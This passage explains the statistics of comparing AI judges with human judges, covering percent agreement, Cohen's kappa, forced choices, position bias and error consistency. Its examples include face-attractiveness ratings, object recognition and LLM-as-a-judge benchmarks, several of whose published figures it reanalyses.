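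Grandas and colleagues cannot divide their human ratings this way because each person rated each face once. If their raters were as consistent as Hönekopp's, whose two ratings of the same faces correlated at about 0.73, shared taste would make up about 48 percent (0.35 / 0.73) of stable taste, close to Hönekopp's estimate of one half.

### How often a model agrees with itself

Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the same model can give the same photograph different ratings. Grandas and colleagues measured this in a pilot by having each model rate all the faces 20 to 30 times. The reliability of a single run is roughly the correlation between two runs by the same model. With median cut-offs, the formula above converts that correlation into the share of faces that would get the same label in both runs.

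| Model | Reliability of one run | Same label in two runs | Runs used in the main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.79 | 79% | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.79 | 79% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 75% | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.32 | 60% | 41 |

Two single ratings from Grok would match about as often as ratings from two different people. Claude and GPT were roughly as consistent as Hönekopp's raters, whose own ratings a week apart correlated at 0.73, which corresponds to 76 percent agreement. The comparison is loose because people can change their minds in a week, whereas a model's runs differ because of random sampling.

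The researchers wanted average ratings with a reliability of at least 0.95. The reliability of an average of k runs is

k × R / [1 + (k − 1) × R],

where R is the reliability of one run. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it also lies behind Hönekopp's example of the 80 judges. With R = 0.79, six runs are enough. With R = 0.32, it takes 41.

Averaging also explains why the paper describes Grok as using the narrowest range even though its standard deviation of 0.87 is the largest of the four models. If the published figure includes every run, only about a third of its variance reflects differences between faces. Grok's average ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the smallest of the four.

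All the models' correlations in the paper use these averaged ratings, while each person's rating is a single judgement. Grandas and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the models. A user who asks a chatbot once gets a single rating, so a fair one-to-one comparison would use one run. That would multiply the expected correlation by √(R / 0.95), reducing GPT's from 0.45 to about 0.41 and Grok's from 0.33 to about 0.19. With median cut-offs, GPT would then match a person on about 63 percent of faces and Grok on about 56 percent, while two people would match on 61 percent.

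An earlier study by Kramer (2025), which Grandas and colleagues discuss, used single ratings from ChatGPT and found that people agreed with each other more than with the model. This difference in method may partly explain the conflicting results, but probably not fully, because GPT's estimated single-run correlation is still above the human 0.35. Kramer's 63 raters judged 40 white faces, and people may agree more about a uniform set of faces than about the more varied London photographs.

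Asking the same model many times and averaging its answers gives a result closer to the model's typical answer, but it cannot add information about a person's private taste. Even with no random variation in its answers, GPT's correlation with a typical person would rise only from 0.45 to about 0.46.

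## Choosing the more attractive of two faces

A researcher can avoid cut-offs by showing a judge two faces and asking which is more attractive. Psychologists call this a forced choice, because the judge may not answer "both" or "neither". Only how the judge ranks the two faces matters. If a model rates every face two points higher than a person does, the model and the person will still pick the same face from every pair.

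The design also makes chance agreement one half if a computer randomly decides which face appears on the left, separately for each judge. A model that always picks the left-hand face will then match a person on half of the pairs, on average, and so will a model that picks at random. Kappa is therefore 2pₒ − 1, and calculating it doesn't require the base rates. Agreement of 62 percent gave kappas of 0.24 and −0.19 in the yes-or-no tables, but here it always gives 0.24. If the judges compare every possible pair from a set of faces and have no ties, this kappa equals Kendall's tau, an older measure of rank correlation.

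### Why the order of the faces matters

The coin tosses have to be separate because judges may favour one side. If a person and a model see the same layout and each picks the left face 70 percent of the time, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of pairs without sharing any taste in faces.

Many models favour one position. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, studied models that judge computer-generated pictures. One model compared groups of eight pictures two at a time, seeing each pair in only one order. Reshuffling the pictures changed the overall winner in 48 percent of groups. Asking about each pair twice, with the positions swapped, corrects for this. Let s be the strength of the model's preference for picture A and b the advantage of being shown first, both in log-odds. The model's answer is s + b when A comes first and s − b when A comes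 second, so the two answers add up to 2s and the advantage cancels. With this method, and a rule for settling cycles and ties, reshuffling never changed the winner, and the winning pictures also had higher human ratings.

Showing more than two pictures at once causes a different problem, because a worse picture can change which of the good ones wins. Chang and colleagues showed five models sets of three good pictures with a worse one added. Across the models, the winner among the good pictures depended on which worse picture was added in 34 to 46 percent of sets. When they instead added near-identical copies of a single worse picture, the winner changed in 9 to 18 percent of sets.

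Randomising positions keeps chance agreement at one half, but the model's choices can still depend on the order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models choose between summaries of news articles. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the layout. When positions are random, a model matches a person on only about half of those pairs, so a model that reverses on 53 percent of pairs cannot agree with anyone on more than about 73 percent of all pairs. Neither study used photographs of real faces, for which the effect could be larger or smaller.

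### Very attractive faces against very unattractive ones

In *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, Kramer (2025) gave ChatGPT pairs of faces, one that people had rated high and one they had rated low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database and showed people with neutral expressions in identical grey T-shirts. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* that ChatGPT chose the face people had rated higher in more than 85 percent of the 360 pairs, and "nearly every time" for attractiveness. If each trait had 120 pairs, an overall rate of 85 percent and a rate near 100 percent for attractiveness would mean an average of about 78 percent for the other two traits.

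These results depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of r with the average human ratings, and two faces are d standard deviations apart in those ratings. The difference between the model's two scores then has an expected value of rd, plus random variation with a standard deviation of √[2(1 − r²)]. The model picks the higher-rated face unless the random part outweighs the expected part, so

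agreement = Φ( rd / √[2(1 − r²)] ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For pairs drawn at random, the arcsine formula for median cut-offs applies unchanged, because the difference between two random faces is equally likely to be positive or negative for each judge.

The next table uses three correlations with the average human rating: 0.75 for the better commercial models on the London photographs, 0.59 for a typical person on the same photographs, and 0.52 for ChatGPT in Kramer's second study.

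| Gap between the two faces | r = 0.75 | r = 0.59 | r = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 77% | 70% | 67% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 66% | 60% | 59% |
| 1 standard deviation | 79% | 70% | 67% |
| 2 standard deviations | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 94% | 90% |

A gap of three standard deviations could separate a face in the top 7 percent from one in the bottom 7 percent. On such pairs, even the weakest judge in the table picks the higher-rated face nine times out of ten. Near-perfect agreement on extreme pairs shows that a model's choices depend at least partly on attractiveness, but it is weak evidence of how the model would order two ordinary faces.

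Kramer's second study suggests lower agreement. ChatGPT and 63 people rated the same 40 white faces from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of about 0.52 with the average human rating and about 0.36 with a single person's. For random pairs of faces, those correlations imply that ChatGPT would agree with the average 67 percent of the time and with one person 62 percent of the time. They also imply a correlation of about 0.47 between two people, who would agree on about 66 percent of pairs. In the London photographs, by contrast, GPT would agree with one person more often than two people would agree with each other. Its correlation of 0.45 with one person implies agreement on 65 percent of pairs, compared with 61 percent for two people.

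ChatGPT rated the faces twice, and its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people. Some of its disagreement with people therefore came from inconsistency in its own ratings.

Extreme pairs can also hide a bias. Kramer paired the highest-rated faces of one racial group with the lowest-rated faces of another, and ChatGPT chose the higher-rated face in 58 of 60 pairs. Dolan notes that this test could detect only overt bias. According to the formula, a model with r = 0.75 that added half a standard deviation to the score of every face in one group would favour that group 70 percent of the time when choosing between equally rated faces from different groups. But in 60 pairs with a gap of three standard deviations, and the favoured group rated higher in half of them, the bias would lower the expected agreement only from 59.5 pairs to 59.0.

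Chance is one half for a single choice, but not for a combination of choices. Kramer also tested for a halo effect, in which attractive people seem to have other good qualities. Dolan reports that in 92.5 percent of pairs, ChatGPT chose the face it had found more attractive for at least one of three qualities: intelligence, sociability and confidence. Three independent coin tosses would produce this result in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent of pairs. A separate percentage for each quality would be much easier to interpret.

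### Random pairs and a human baseline

In *DisFace3DNet*, published in October 2026, Rao, Luximon and Zhang trained a model on a public set of 5,500 rated photographs to predict a face's average attractiveness rating. The model adds up seven scores, including ones for facial shape, skin, hair and expression. Its overall predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human ratings of photographs it had not trained on, which implies agreement on about 85 percent of random pairs.

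Rao and colleagues also report that the model ranked 96.8 percent of pairs in the same order as the human ratings. That figure is too high for randomly chosen pairs at this correlation. It probably excludes pairs with close ratings, just as one part of the training skipped pairs less than 0.6 points apart on the five-point scale.

Nobody had labelled the components separately, so the researchers asked 20 people to check them. Each person saw random pairs of photographs, in random left-right order, and chose the face with the more attractive shape, skin, hair or expression, or answered "unsure". The researchers collected 400 responses for each component.

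| Component | Same choice as the model | Opposite choice | Unsure | Agreement without "unsure" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial shape | 241 | 88 | 71 | 73% (68–78%) |
| Skin | 214 | 79 | 107 | 73% (68–78%) |
| Hair | 221 | 117 | 62 | 65% (60–70%) |
| Expression | 123 | 171 | 106 | 42% (36–48%) |

Rao and colleagues calculated the human-human baseline from the same pairs. For every definite answer, they took the share of other people who had chosen the same face. On shape, skin and hair, the model agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. As with yes-or-no labels, a model can do this just by giving the typical answer.

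Pooling people's answers again raises the score. Across shape, skin and hair, the model matched 70 percent of individual choices but 83 percent of majority choices. The 83 percent figure also excludes tied votes, so it covers somewhat easier pairs.

People might have ignored the instructions and picked the more attractive face. Rao and colleagues tested this with pairs in which the face with the higher component score had the lower overall rating. On those pairs, 61 percent of people's definite answers agreed with the component score, compared with 75 percent on the rest. Overall attractiveness therefore probably influenced their answers without fully explaining them.

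These percentages show how well the model judges parts of a face. They are not directly comparable with Kramer's results, because choosing the better hair is a different task from choosing the more attractive person.

### Agreement below one half

With yes-or-no labels, agreement below 50 percent can result from rater shift, as it did for GPT and a person at a shared cut-off of 4. In a forced choice with randomised positions, agreement below 50 percent results from either bad luck or a tendency for the two raters to order the faces in opposite ways.

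For expression, the model matched 42 percent of definite answers, a kappa of −0.16. Reversing all its choices would have raised agreement to 58 percent. The published interval lies wholly below the 50 percent expected by chance, so the result is worse than the weak alignment Rao and colleagues describe. However, the interval may be too narrow, because it treats the 294 answers as independent when they concern only 80 pairs of photographs. If everyone who saw a pair had given the same answer, there would in effect be only 80 observations, and the interval would run from about 31 to 53 percent. People agreed little about expressions, so the correct interval is probably closer to the published one.

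The task was also awkward because people had to imagine each face with a neutral expression, then decide which of the two actual expressions improved its face more. The photographs did not show the same person with different expressions, so the model had no examples that isolated the effect of expression. Disagreement among people explains why no model could score very high here, but it would pull the score towards one half, not below it.

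*Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics* (Roygaga and Bharati, 2026) reports a clearer reversal. The study tested six models that score how well a caption fits a picture. For each pair of faces, it checked whether the face with the higher human rating also had the higher score for a caption such as "a photo of a trustworthy face". On one set of photographs, a model called MERU agreed with the human order in only 32.5 percent of pairs. Reversing its choices would have given 67.5 percent agreement, so its scores did contain information about how trustworthy people found the faces, but they tended to be higher for the face people rated less trustworthy.

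With the simple caption, agreement on attractiveness ranged from 50.5 to 69.7 percent across the six models and three sets of photographs, and averaged 61 percent. Roygaga and Bharati then replaced it with captions that a larger model had written about the attractiveness of each face, and agreement rose to between 64.1 and 82.0 percent. The average was 77 percent with captions from one larger model and 71 percent with captions from another. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the larger models' judgement of the faces, which the captions passed on to the smaller models.

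### What to do with "unsure"

Rao and colleagues let people answer "unsure", which a strict forced choice does not allow. People chose it for 16 to 27 percent of responses, depending on the component. The main figures exclude these responses, but they could instead be counted as disagreements or as half a match each. Half a match is what people would score on average if they had to choose and tossed a coin.

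| Component | "Unsure" left out | Counted as half a match | Counted as disagreement | Coin-tossing model, if "unsure" is disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial shape | 73% | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| Skin | 73% | 67% | 54% | 37% |
| Hair | 65% | 63% | 55% | 42% |
| Expression | 42% | 44% | 31% | 37% |

Leaving out "unsure" answers makes the remaining pairs easier, much as choosing extreme faces does, except that people select the pairs themselves through their answers. The result then measures only how often the model shares a person's preference when the person has one. Giving "unsure" answers half credit provides a better estimate of what a compulsory choice would have shown.

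Counting "unsure" as disagreement lowers the chance level as well as the score. For shape, skin and hair together, Rao and colleagues report that agreement falls from 70.4 to 56.3 percent under this rule. The model always picks a face, so it can never match an "unsure". Since 20 percent of these responses were "unsure", a model that guessed at random would score 40 percent rather than 50, and a perfect one would score 80 percent.

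Researchers can also let models answer "equal". In Zarei and colleagues' experiments, doing this and having the models assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. But a model that answers "equal" on the hard pairs looks more reliable partly because it makes fewer choices. To compare models fairly with people, researchers should give both the same options and report how often each declined to choose.

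### Neither face, or both

A forced choice between two faces does not show whether a judge would call either one attractive. Suppose a person rates two faces 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale, while a model rates them 5 and 6. Both choose the second face. But if "attractive" means a rating above 4, the person calls neither face attractive and the model calls both attractive, so they disagree about each face despite making the same choice.

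*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* criticises Kramer's pairs on these grounds, and because they leave out faces in the middle of the range. In its own ratings, agreement depends heavily on the question asked. Assuming normal distributions, as for the cut-offs, GPT and a person would choose the same face in about 65 percent of random pairs but give the same label to only 48 percent of faces at a shared cut-off of 4.

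A choice also does not show how strong the preference was, and a judge's choices may not form a ranking. Someone might prefer Anna to Beth, Beth to Clara and Clara to Anna. Such cycles were rare in Zarei and colleagues' experiments, occurring in at most 1.7 percent of the sets of three in which all of a model's choices stayed the same when the order changed. After each choice, a researcher can also ask people and models whether they find each face attractive, yes or no, but base rates and rater shift then matter again.

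## Object recognition: whether people and networks fail on the same images

A picture of a car or a dog has a correct label, whereas there is no correct answer to how attractive a face is. Researchers who study object recognition can therefore ask whether a person and a network make mistakes on the same pictures. If a network recognises objects the way people do, it should tend to misclassify the same pictures.

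Percent agreement is a poor guide here because two accurate judges will agree on most pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 95 percent of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5 percent of pictures, by the same arithmetic as for the doctors who each accepted 95 percent of answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore recorded each answer only as right or wrong and applied Cohen's kappa to these outcomes, calling the result error consistency. It is zero when two judges' mistakes coincide only as often as would be expected from their accuracies alone.

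The pictures and human answers came from earlier experiments. In the largest, ten people and a set of networks sorted the same 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures into 16 categories. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. An answer was correct if it matched the shape.

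One of the networks, CORnet-S, imitates some of the brain's feedback connections. Its creators called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the pathway that recognises objects, because it scored so well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with primate brains and behaviour. ResNet-50 is a standard network without such feedback. The kappas below are published, and the other columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

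| Cue-conflict pictures | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77% | 65% | 0.331 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 37% | 32% | 0.068 | 0.12 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 37% | 32% | 0.066 | 0.12 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 91% | 70% | 0.711 | about 1 |

CORnet-S's mistakes were no more like a person's than ResNet-50's were. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored slightly higher than both, at 0.080. The two newer networks' mistakes were far more alike than two people's were. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the networks of the time were probably using very different strategies, and that CORnet-S behaved like an ordinary network.

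### How much of the gap was accuracy?

The last column of the table complicates this conclusion. People named the shape in about 78 percent of the cue-conflict pictures, and ResNet-50 and CORnet-S in only 18 percent. On at least 60 of every 100 pictures, then, the person had to be right and the network wrong. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give the resulting limit. If two judges' accuracies differ by d,

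kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

With d = 0.6, kappa cannot exceed about 0.12. Kappa between ResNet-50 and a person was 55 percent of its maximum, while kappa between two people was 43 percent of its maximum. These figures imply that a person recognised about 90 percent of the pictures that ResNet-50 got right, and 85 percent of those that another person got right. The few shapes ResNet-50 could name were mostly ones that people found easy.

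The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that different shapes were hard for the network and for people. It mainly reflects how often the network misclassified shapes that people recognised. That difference is real, since networks of this kind tend to classify images by texture, but it was already clear from the accuracies.

Qian and colleagues also question the high kappas between networks. The networks had learned 1,000 narrow categories, and the 2020 analysis averaged their probabilities to get 16 broad ones. On line drawings, this averaging strongly biased the networks towards some answers, so they failed on many of the same pictures. When Qian and colleagues fitted a new classifier to each network's internal activity, the kappas between networks became much less extreme.

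Their alternative, decision variable correlation, ignores where each judge draws the line between two answers. It assumes that a judge who must choose between, say, "car" and "chair" first reduces the picture to a single number, and answers "car" if that number is above a cut-off. The method estimates the numbers and correlates them:

1. Record each judge's internal response to every picture. For a monkey this is the activity of about 100 neurons, and for a network it is the activity of the layer before the output.
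2. Reduce each response to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates cars from chairs.
3. Measure how far along that direction each picture falls.
4. Correlate the two judges' measurements separately for the cars and for the chairs. Otherwise they would correlate just because both judges can tell a car from a chair.
5. Correct for measurement noise by comparing two halves of the same judge's neurons or units, then average over all pairs of categories.

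| | Decision variable correlation | Kappa on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| A network and a monkey (average) | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The networks still resembled the monkeys less than the monkeys resembled each other, so that part of the 2020 conclusion also holds with this measure, although a single pair of monkeys is a weak baseline. The networks' average kappa with one another was only 0.23, about the same as the kappa between the two monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on a standard test tended to have lower correlations with the monkeys.

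### Where newer networks stand

Networks have since become much more accurate on distorted pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other photographs, and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. The best networks matched or beat the best person on most distortions. Error consistency between people and networks still ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues infer that the new networks do well by using methods people do not use.

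Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, narrowed the gap between people and a network called OpenCLIP by blurring the pictures before showing them to the network. They did this because the eye loses fine detail at a brief glance. The comparison covers 17 sets of altered pictures.

| Judge | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
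|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |

Blurring made OpenCLIP less accurate but more humanlike. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent, and that this maximum falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent. A network that is always right is in effect a constant labeller, so its kappa with everyone is zero. Error consistency can therefore fall simply because a network no longer makes the mistakes people make.

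Error consistency also depends on how hard the pictures are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much they hurt human accuracy. On the most severe ones, people were guessing, and their error consistency with one another was very low. On moderately hard pictures, people were more consistent with one another than networks were with people, a difference that a single average over easy and impossible pictures hides.

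In the newest results, on one task, some models are as consistent with people as people are with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes that the ten people in the 2020 analysis had seen. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Four commercial models scored at least as high: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). Another 30 models were more accurate than people but less consistent with them. They included Claude Opus 4.7 (0.329), so a newer version is not necessarily more consistent with people.

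Eighty pictures are too few to say that Claude Opus 4.6 is more typical than a person. Its confidence interval includes 0.489, and when Athreya and Malladi scored each person against the other nine, the highest score was 0.616. But although it was fair to say in 2020 that networks and people fail on different pictures, that is no longer true of every model on every task.

### When there is no correct answer

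None of this transfers directly to attractiveness, where kappa has to compare the labels themselves. If one rater tends to give higher ratings than the other, this limits kappa just as a difference in accuracy limits error consistency.

A researcher could treat the majority opinion as the correct answer, but error consistency would then measure whether two judges depart from the majority on the same faces more often than chance. With two labels, the judges are both "right" or both "wrong" exactly when they give the same label, so percent agreement stays the same and only chance agreement changes. Suppose the majority finds half the faces attractive, and a person and a model each match the majority on 80 percent of faces and depart from it independently. They agree on 68 percent of faces. Kappa on the labels is 0.36, because both judges mostly share the majority's taste. Error consistency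 is zero, because 68 percent is exactly the agreement expected by chance when both judges are 80 percent accurate.

Error consistency could be useful for studying private taste. A value above zero would mean the model departs from the majority on some of the same faces as a particular person. The majority would have to be calculated from other people's votes, since including the person's own vote would distort the comparison.

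Decision variable correlation is easier to apply to attractiveness. Researchers can't record 100 neurons from each person who rates faces, but Stephen Sebastian and Wilson Geisler devised a version in 2018 that needs only the choices. When ratings are on a scale, a researcher can correlate the scores directly, as in the illustration with GPT-5.3 and a person, where the same correlation of 0.45 gave kappas of 0.15 and 0.30.

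Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer another way to read kappa that works for faces. A hypothetical model copies a person's label for some share of the faces and chooses the rest without reference to the person. If the person's labels are evenly split, kappa equals the share copied, whatever the model's base rate. LLaVA-NeXT's kappa of about 0.18 on CelebA is what a model would get by copying 18 percent of the labels. This describes the size of the agreement but doesn't show how LLaVA-NeXT produced it.

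### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa calculated from a sample of faces would have been somewhat different with other faces. Cohen's 1960 paper gave a formula for its standard error, the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n] / (1 − pₑ).

The 95 percent confidence interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The original formula for the standard error treats chance agreement, pₑ, as a known constant, but researchers estimate it from the same table as the observed agreement, pₒ. Joseph Fleiss, Cohen and B. S. Everitt published a corrected formula in 1969. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many later publications, including a textbook by Martin Bland, still used the old one.

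The two formulas agree when both judges split their labels evenly, but they can differ greatly when one label is rare. For the two doctors who each accepted 95 percent of 2,000 medical answers, the old formula gives an interval from −0.15 to 0.13, and the corrected one gives the published interval, from −0.05 to 0.03. A sample that happens to contain more rejections lowers both observed and chance agreement, so kappa hardly changes. The old formula gives a wider interval because it lets only observed agreement vary.

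A computer can also find the interval without a formula, by bootstrapping:

1. From the n faces in the study, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep the person's and the model's labels for each face together.
2. Recalculate percent agreement, chance agreement and kappa.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the kappas. The rest span the 95 percent interval.

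To find how large a kappa could arise by chance, Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of judges whose mistakes were unrelated. They gave each pair 160 or 1,280 trials and recorded the range of kappas. A kappa from real judges that falls outside the middle 95 percent of that range is unlikely to be a coincidence. Bootstrapping is more useful for judging how strong the agreement is.

When the human labels are evenly split, kappa is 2pₒ − 1, so its margin of error is twice that of percent agreement. LLaVA-NeXT matched the "Attractive" label on 59 percent of 1,000 faces. The next table shows what 59 percent agreement would mean at other sample sizes.

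| Number of faces | Kappa | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.18 | ±0.30 | −0.12 to 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.18 | ±0.19 | −0.01 to 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.18 | ±0.10 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | ±0.06 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | ±0.02 | 0.16 to 0.20 |

With 40 faces, the model's agreement with the person could be anywhere from no better than chance to higher than most people's. With 1,000 faces, the agreement is clearly above chance but weak. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many faces.

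Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge and an accuracy of around 75 percent, never above 90. The equivalent for faces is to avoid samples in which nearly every label is the same. If the sample is small and lopsided, some bootstrap draws will contain only faces to which one judge gave the same label. Kappa is zero for those draws, which pulls the bootstrap results downwards overall.

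Klein and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2021 comparison of 52 networks with people. The gap between networks and people was well outside the margin of error, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones averaged 0.88, so about 94 percent of pairs of networks kept their order. They give this share as 88 percent, which is tau itself. Most of the uncertainty was about networks with similar scores.

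But overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. When both have labelled the same faces, a researcher should calculate both kappas from each bootstrap sample and record the difference. Athreya and Malladi note that this gives a tighter comparison than two separate intervals, because an unusually easy set of faces tends to raise both scores.

Resampling faces also leaves out the variation between people. If one person labelled ten thousand faces, we could estimate very precisely how well a model agrees with that person, but we would learn little about how well it agrees with anyone else. Among the ten people who identified silhouettes, kappa ranged from 0.15 for one pair to 0.81 for another. Some of that spread is noise from the small set of pictures, but a study with a single human judge could not have detected any spread.

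## Language models as judges of text: 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.5

Companies that build chatbots often use one language model to judge the answers of others, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. The judge is typically given a question with two answers, A and B, and picks A, B or a tie. Researchers check the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's.

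Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, checked 21 models from nine companies and collected about 541,000 verdicts. One of their three tests used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench that human experts had already judged. The models matched the experts on 79 to 85 percent of these, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call the difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance matches.

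| Model | Percent agreement | Rank | Kappa | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 1 | 0.484 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 2 | 0.511 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 6 | 0.440 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 8 | 0.457 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 21 | 0.376 | 21 |

The models rank differently by percent agreement and by kappa. Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth by percent agreement and thirteenth by kappa, and GPT-5.4 is behind it on one measure and ahead of it on the other. Neither ranking is very reliable, because the models ranked sixth to seventeenth by kappa are all within 0.03 of one another, about the margin of error for a single model.

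### Chance is too small to explain the gap

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the gap between the two measures:

percent agreement − kappa = (1 − pₒ) × pₑ / (1 − pₑ).

Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, the rate for three equally common labels. At 85 percent agreement, kappa would then be 0.775, which is 7.5 points below percent agreement. If chance agreement were one half, kappa would be 0.70 and the gap would be 15 points. The published gaps between percent agreement and kappa are larger, at 34 to 41 points.

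The published figures would require chance agreement of between 66 and 72 percent. With two labels, 72 percent would require the model and the experts each to favour the same position, A or B, in about 83 percent of comparisons. Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced, which rules this out.

They also wrongly write that balanced labels raise chance agreement. Balanced labels lower it, whether there are two labels or three. If both judges use three labels at the same rates, chance agreement is 33 percent when the labels are equally common and 66 percent when their shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent.

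### Ties count in one measure only

Ties are the likely cause. Norman and colleagues define percent agreement only over comparisons in which the experts named a winner, and they repeat this restriction in their appendix on software settings. That appendix gives the standard formula for kappa without the restriction, and another lists MT-Bench's labels as A, B and tie. The 85 percent therefore appears to cover only the comparisons with a winner, while the kappa of 0.5 appears to cover all 2,391 comparisons.

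The published numbers fit this reading closely. Suppose the experts called a share t of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between A and B. Suppose also that a model never answers "tie" and picks the experts' winner in a share w of the comparisons that had one. Over all the comparisons, agreement is (1 − t)w and chance agreement is (1 − t)/2, so

kappa = (2w − 1) × (1 − t) / (1 + t).

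For Claude Sonnet 4, w is 0.843, and the formula gives the published kappa of 0.440 if the experts called 22 percent of comparisons ties. That share was chosen to fit kappa, so the match is weak evidence by itself. But the same assumptions also give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.423, which is the published value. Alpha is slightly lower than kappa because the model and the experts use "tie" at different rates. If this reconstruction is right, the model agreed with the experts on about 66 percent of all comparisons.

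Ties can also explain the changes in rank. Suppose experts judge 1,000 comparisons, choosing A in 400, B in 400 and a tie in 200.

| | Model that never answers "tie" | Model that answers "tie" 80 times |
|---|---|---|
| Matches where the experts named a winner | 680 of 800 | 664 of 800 |
| Matches where the experts called a tie | 0 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Percent agreement, ties left out | 85% | 83% |
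| Percent agreement, all comparisons | 68% | 71% |
| Chance agreement, all comparisons | 40% | 38% |
| Kappa, all comparisons | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The model that never answers "tie" is better at picking winners but has the lower kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa and alpha are almost equal, at 0.511 and 0.506, which suggests that it used "tie" at a rate closer to the experts'. If the experts called 22 percent of comparisons ties, its figures are consistent with it calling about 9 percent ties. Claude Sonnet 4 picked winners almost as well as the leaders, so it probably fell seven places because it rarely or never called a tie.

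Measuring agreement both with and without ties is useful. Leaving out ties is like leaving out "unsure" answers about faces, while including them also tests whether the model can tell when the experts see no difference. But the gap between percent agreement and kappa measures the effect of chance only if both are calculated from the same items and labels.

A kappa of 0.5 also looks better when compared with agreement between humans. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that human experts agreed with one another on 66 percent of labels in a set of 120 MT-Bench comparisons. Their kappa was 0.49, calculated with Joseph Fleiss's version for more than two raters. These two figures imply chance agreement of one third, as expected for three equally common labels. The best of the 21 models seem to agree with experts about as well as experts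 agree with each other, though the human baseline is approximate because it comes from a much smaller set.

### Two labels and no ties

RewardBench, another of the three tests, has 2,981 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred and no ties allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6 percent of these labels with a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.912 that the even-split shortcut gives. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published kappa is 0.886 and the shortcut gives 0.888.

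Norman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap between percent agreement and kappa on RewardBench to imbalanced labels. But they randomized the position of the preferred answer in each pair, so the labels were roughly balanced. When chance agreement is one half, the gap equals the share of mismatches, and it is small here because the models made few mistakes.

Every model's kappa would have been zero without randomized answer positions, because the usual software always puts the human-preferred answer in position A, which makes the human label constant.

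JudgeBench has 350 pairs whose labels depend on which answer is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher percent agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4 against 95.6) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Gemini's figures imply chance agreement of 77 percent, compared with 50 to 54 percent for 17 other models. The human labels were the same for every model, so chance agreement cannot differ this much between models that are nearly always right. Some of Gemini's answers were probably counted in one measure but not the other.

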